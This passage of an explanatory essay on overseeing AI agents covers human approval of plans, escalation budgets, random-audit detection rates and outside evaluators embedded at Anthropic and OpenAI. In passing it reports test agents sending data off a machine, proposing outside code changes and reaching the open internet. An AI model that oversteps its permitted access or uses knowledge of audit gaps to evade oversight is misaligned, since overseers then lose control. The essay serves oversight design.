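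The maintainer was in a much better position than the engineer who reads an agent's summaries. They could read the proposed code itself, they cared about the project, and they lost nothing by refusing. AISI's own staff found out later, when general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test machine, and they stopped all the runs within about an hour. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran, and is now adding it.

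AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but it warns that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier. One successful refusal also isn't evidence of how often maintainers catch such changes. The case supports keeping a person where outside code enters a project and giving that person technical protection as well.

### Plans, fixed limits and escalation

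People seem to engage more with plans than with single permissions, since Claude Code users reject plans far more often. Approving a plan gives a person real control only if something holds the agent to it. If the plan for the double-charging bug names six files and one restart of the payment service, software can allow exactly those and send anything else back to the engineer. But plans often turn out to be wrong once work begins, so a sensible compromise is to let the agent make unplanned changes that are easy to undo and require new approval for any others.

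Some actions should never go ahead on an AI overseer's approval alone. The shop's list of these actions might include deleting data that has no backup and sending a large payment to a new account. It should also include changing the agent's permissions and switching off its logs, which do no direct damage but weaken oversight of everything the agent does afterwards. Ordinary software can enforce the list, so enforcement doesn't depend on a model's judgement. For the most dangerous actions, the shop could borrow the two-person rule from Article 14 and hide the first person's verdict from the second.

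A fixed list covers only the cases somebody thought of in advance, so other doubtful cases need escalation. The shop should base the number of escalations on the engineer's time. If the engineer has an hour a day and a proper look takes three minutes, the engineer can review 20 cases. A classifier that escalates 60 leaves one minute for each, so the engineer again can't review them properly. The least urgent cases should wait until the next day, and an agent that gets no answer should not proceed.

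The best cases to escalate are those that depend on what the user wants, such as whether "clean up the old orders" includes last year's. But escalation can't reveal mistakes the software makes with high confidence.

### What random audits can show

Random audits can find those mistakes, because the sample doesn't depend on the software's opinion. If an auditor checks a share *f* of all actions and *k* of the actions are bad, the chance that the sample includes at least one bad action is about

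1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*.

| Share of actions in the sample | 1 bad action | 10 bad actions | 300 bad actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 95% |
| 10% | 10% | 65% | Almost 100% |
| 50% | 50% | 99.9% | Almost 100% |

A 1% sample therefore has about a 95% chance of revealing a fault that has happened 300 times, but is very likely to miss one that has happened ten times. These figures assume that the auditor recognises every bad action in the sample. If the auditor recognises only half of them, the chance of finding at least one of the 300 falls to about 78%.

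A clean sample is also less reassuring than it sounds. If 1% of all actions were bad, a random sample of 300 would still contain none about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰). So after 300 audits without a fault, the true rate could plausibly be as high as about 1%. At that rate, the shop would have ten bad requests a week, and the firm whose agents take a million actions a week would have 10,000 bad actions. To lower the limit to 0.1%, the auditor would need about 3,000 clean results, which would take 50 hours at a minute each.

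The shop can do better by checking every action where even one fault matters and sampling the rest. If its agent changes the live database 20 times a week, the engineer can audit all 20 changes, plus 1% of the other 980 requests, in about half an hour. The small sample still gives some warning of common faults. The engineer should draw it after the work is finished, from records that the agent can't edit.

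### Evaluators inside AI companies

An engineer who audits the shop's agent still works for the shop, and AI companies have the same problem on a larger scale. In autumn 2026, two of them began to let outside evaluators in. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR, the nonprofit evaluator, had started to receive access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's stated reason is that it wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything, because some information is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors.

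EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six members, with company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools. METR will publish its own findings. Anthropic can't veto them but can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data and details of model design. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, but not what was removed.

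In a separate agreement, Anthropic gave METR eight weeks, with an option to extend, to investigate incidents in which a misconfiguration let Claude reach the open internet during security tests. METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and employees are allowed to share confidential information with it. Like random audits, this wider access could help find incidents that the company missed.

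OpenAI followed in mid-November. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. The four use different methods, so one may catch a problem that another misses, but all of them could miss a problem outside their scopes.

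In September, soon after Anthropic promised the arrangement, Gyges (2026) had already argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not one, because it has too few staff, is too close to the company socially, and has no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. METR itself discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies.

The objection about authority is the strongest. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but a bank can't dismiss its examiners, and a regulator has legal powers to act on what they find, while METR can only publish. How serious the objection about staffing is depends on the team's job. Anthropic runs about 30,000 agents at once, or 5,000 for each member of the METR team, so the team can't watch them all, but it can test the monitors, audit samples and question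 the people who decide what to release. METR's record on independence is fairly good, since it has publicly criticised parts of Anthropic's risk reports.

Publication can still put pressure on a company if readers learn enough to judge the conclusions. Anthropic's redactions made that difficult with METR's October assessment. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI platform Hugging Face, said evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes. Repeatable tests would also help with the problem of who checks the last overseer, because a second evaluator could rerun them to check the first one's results.
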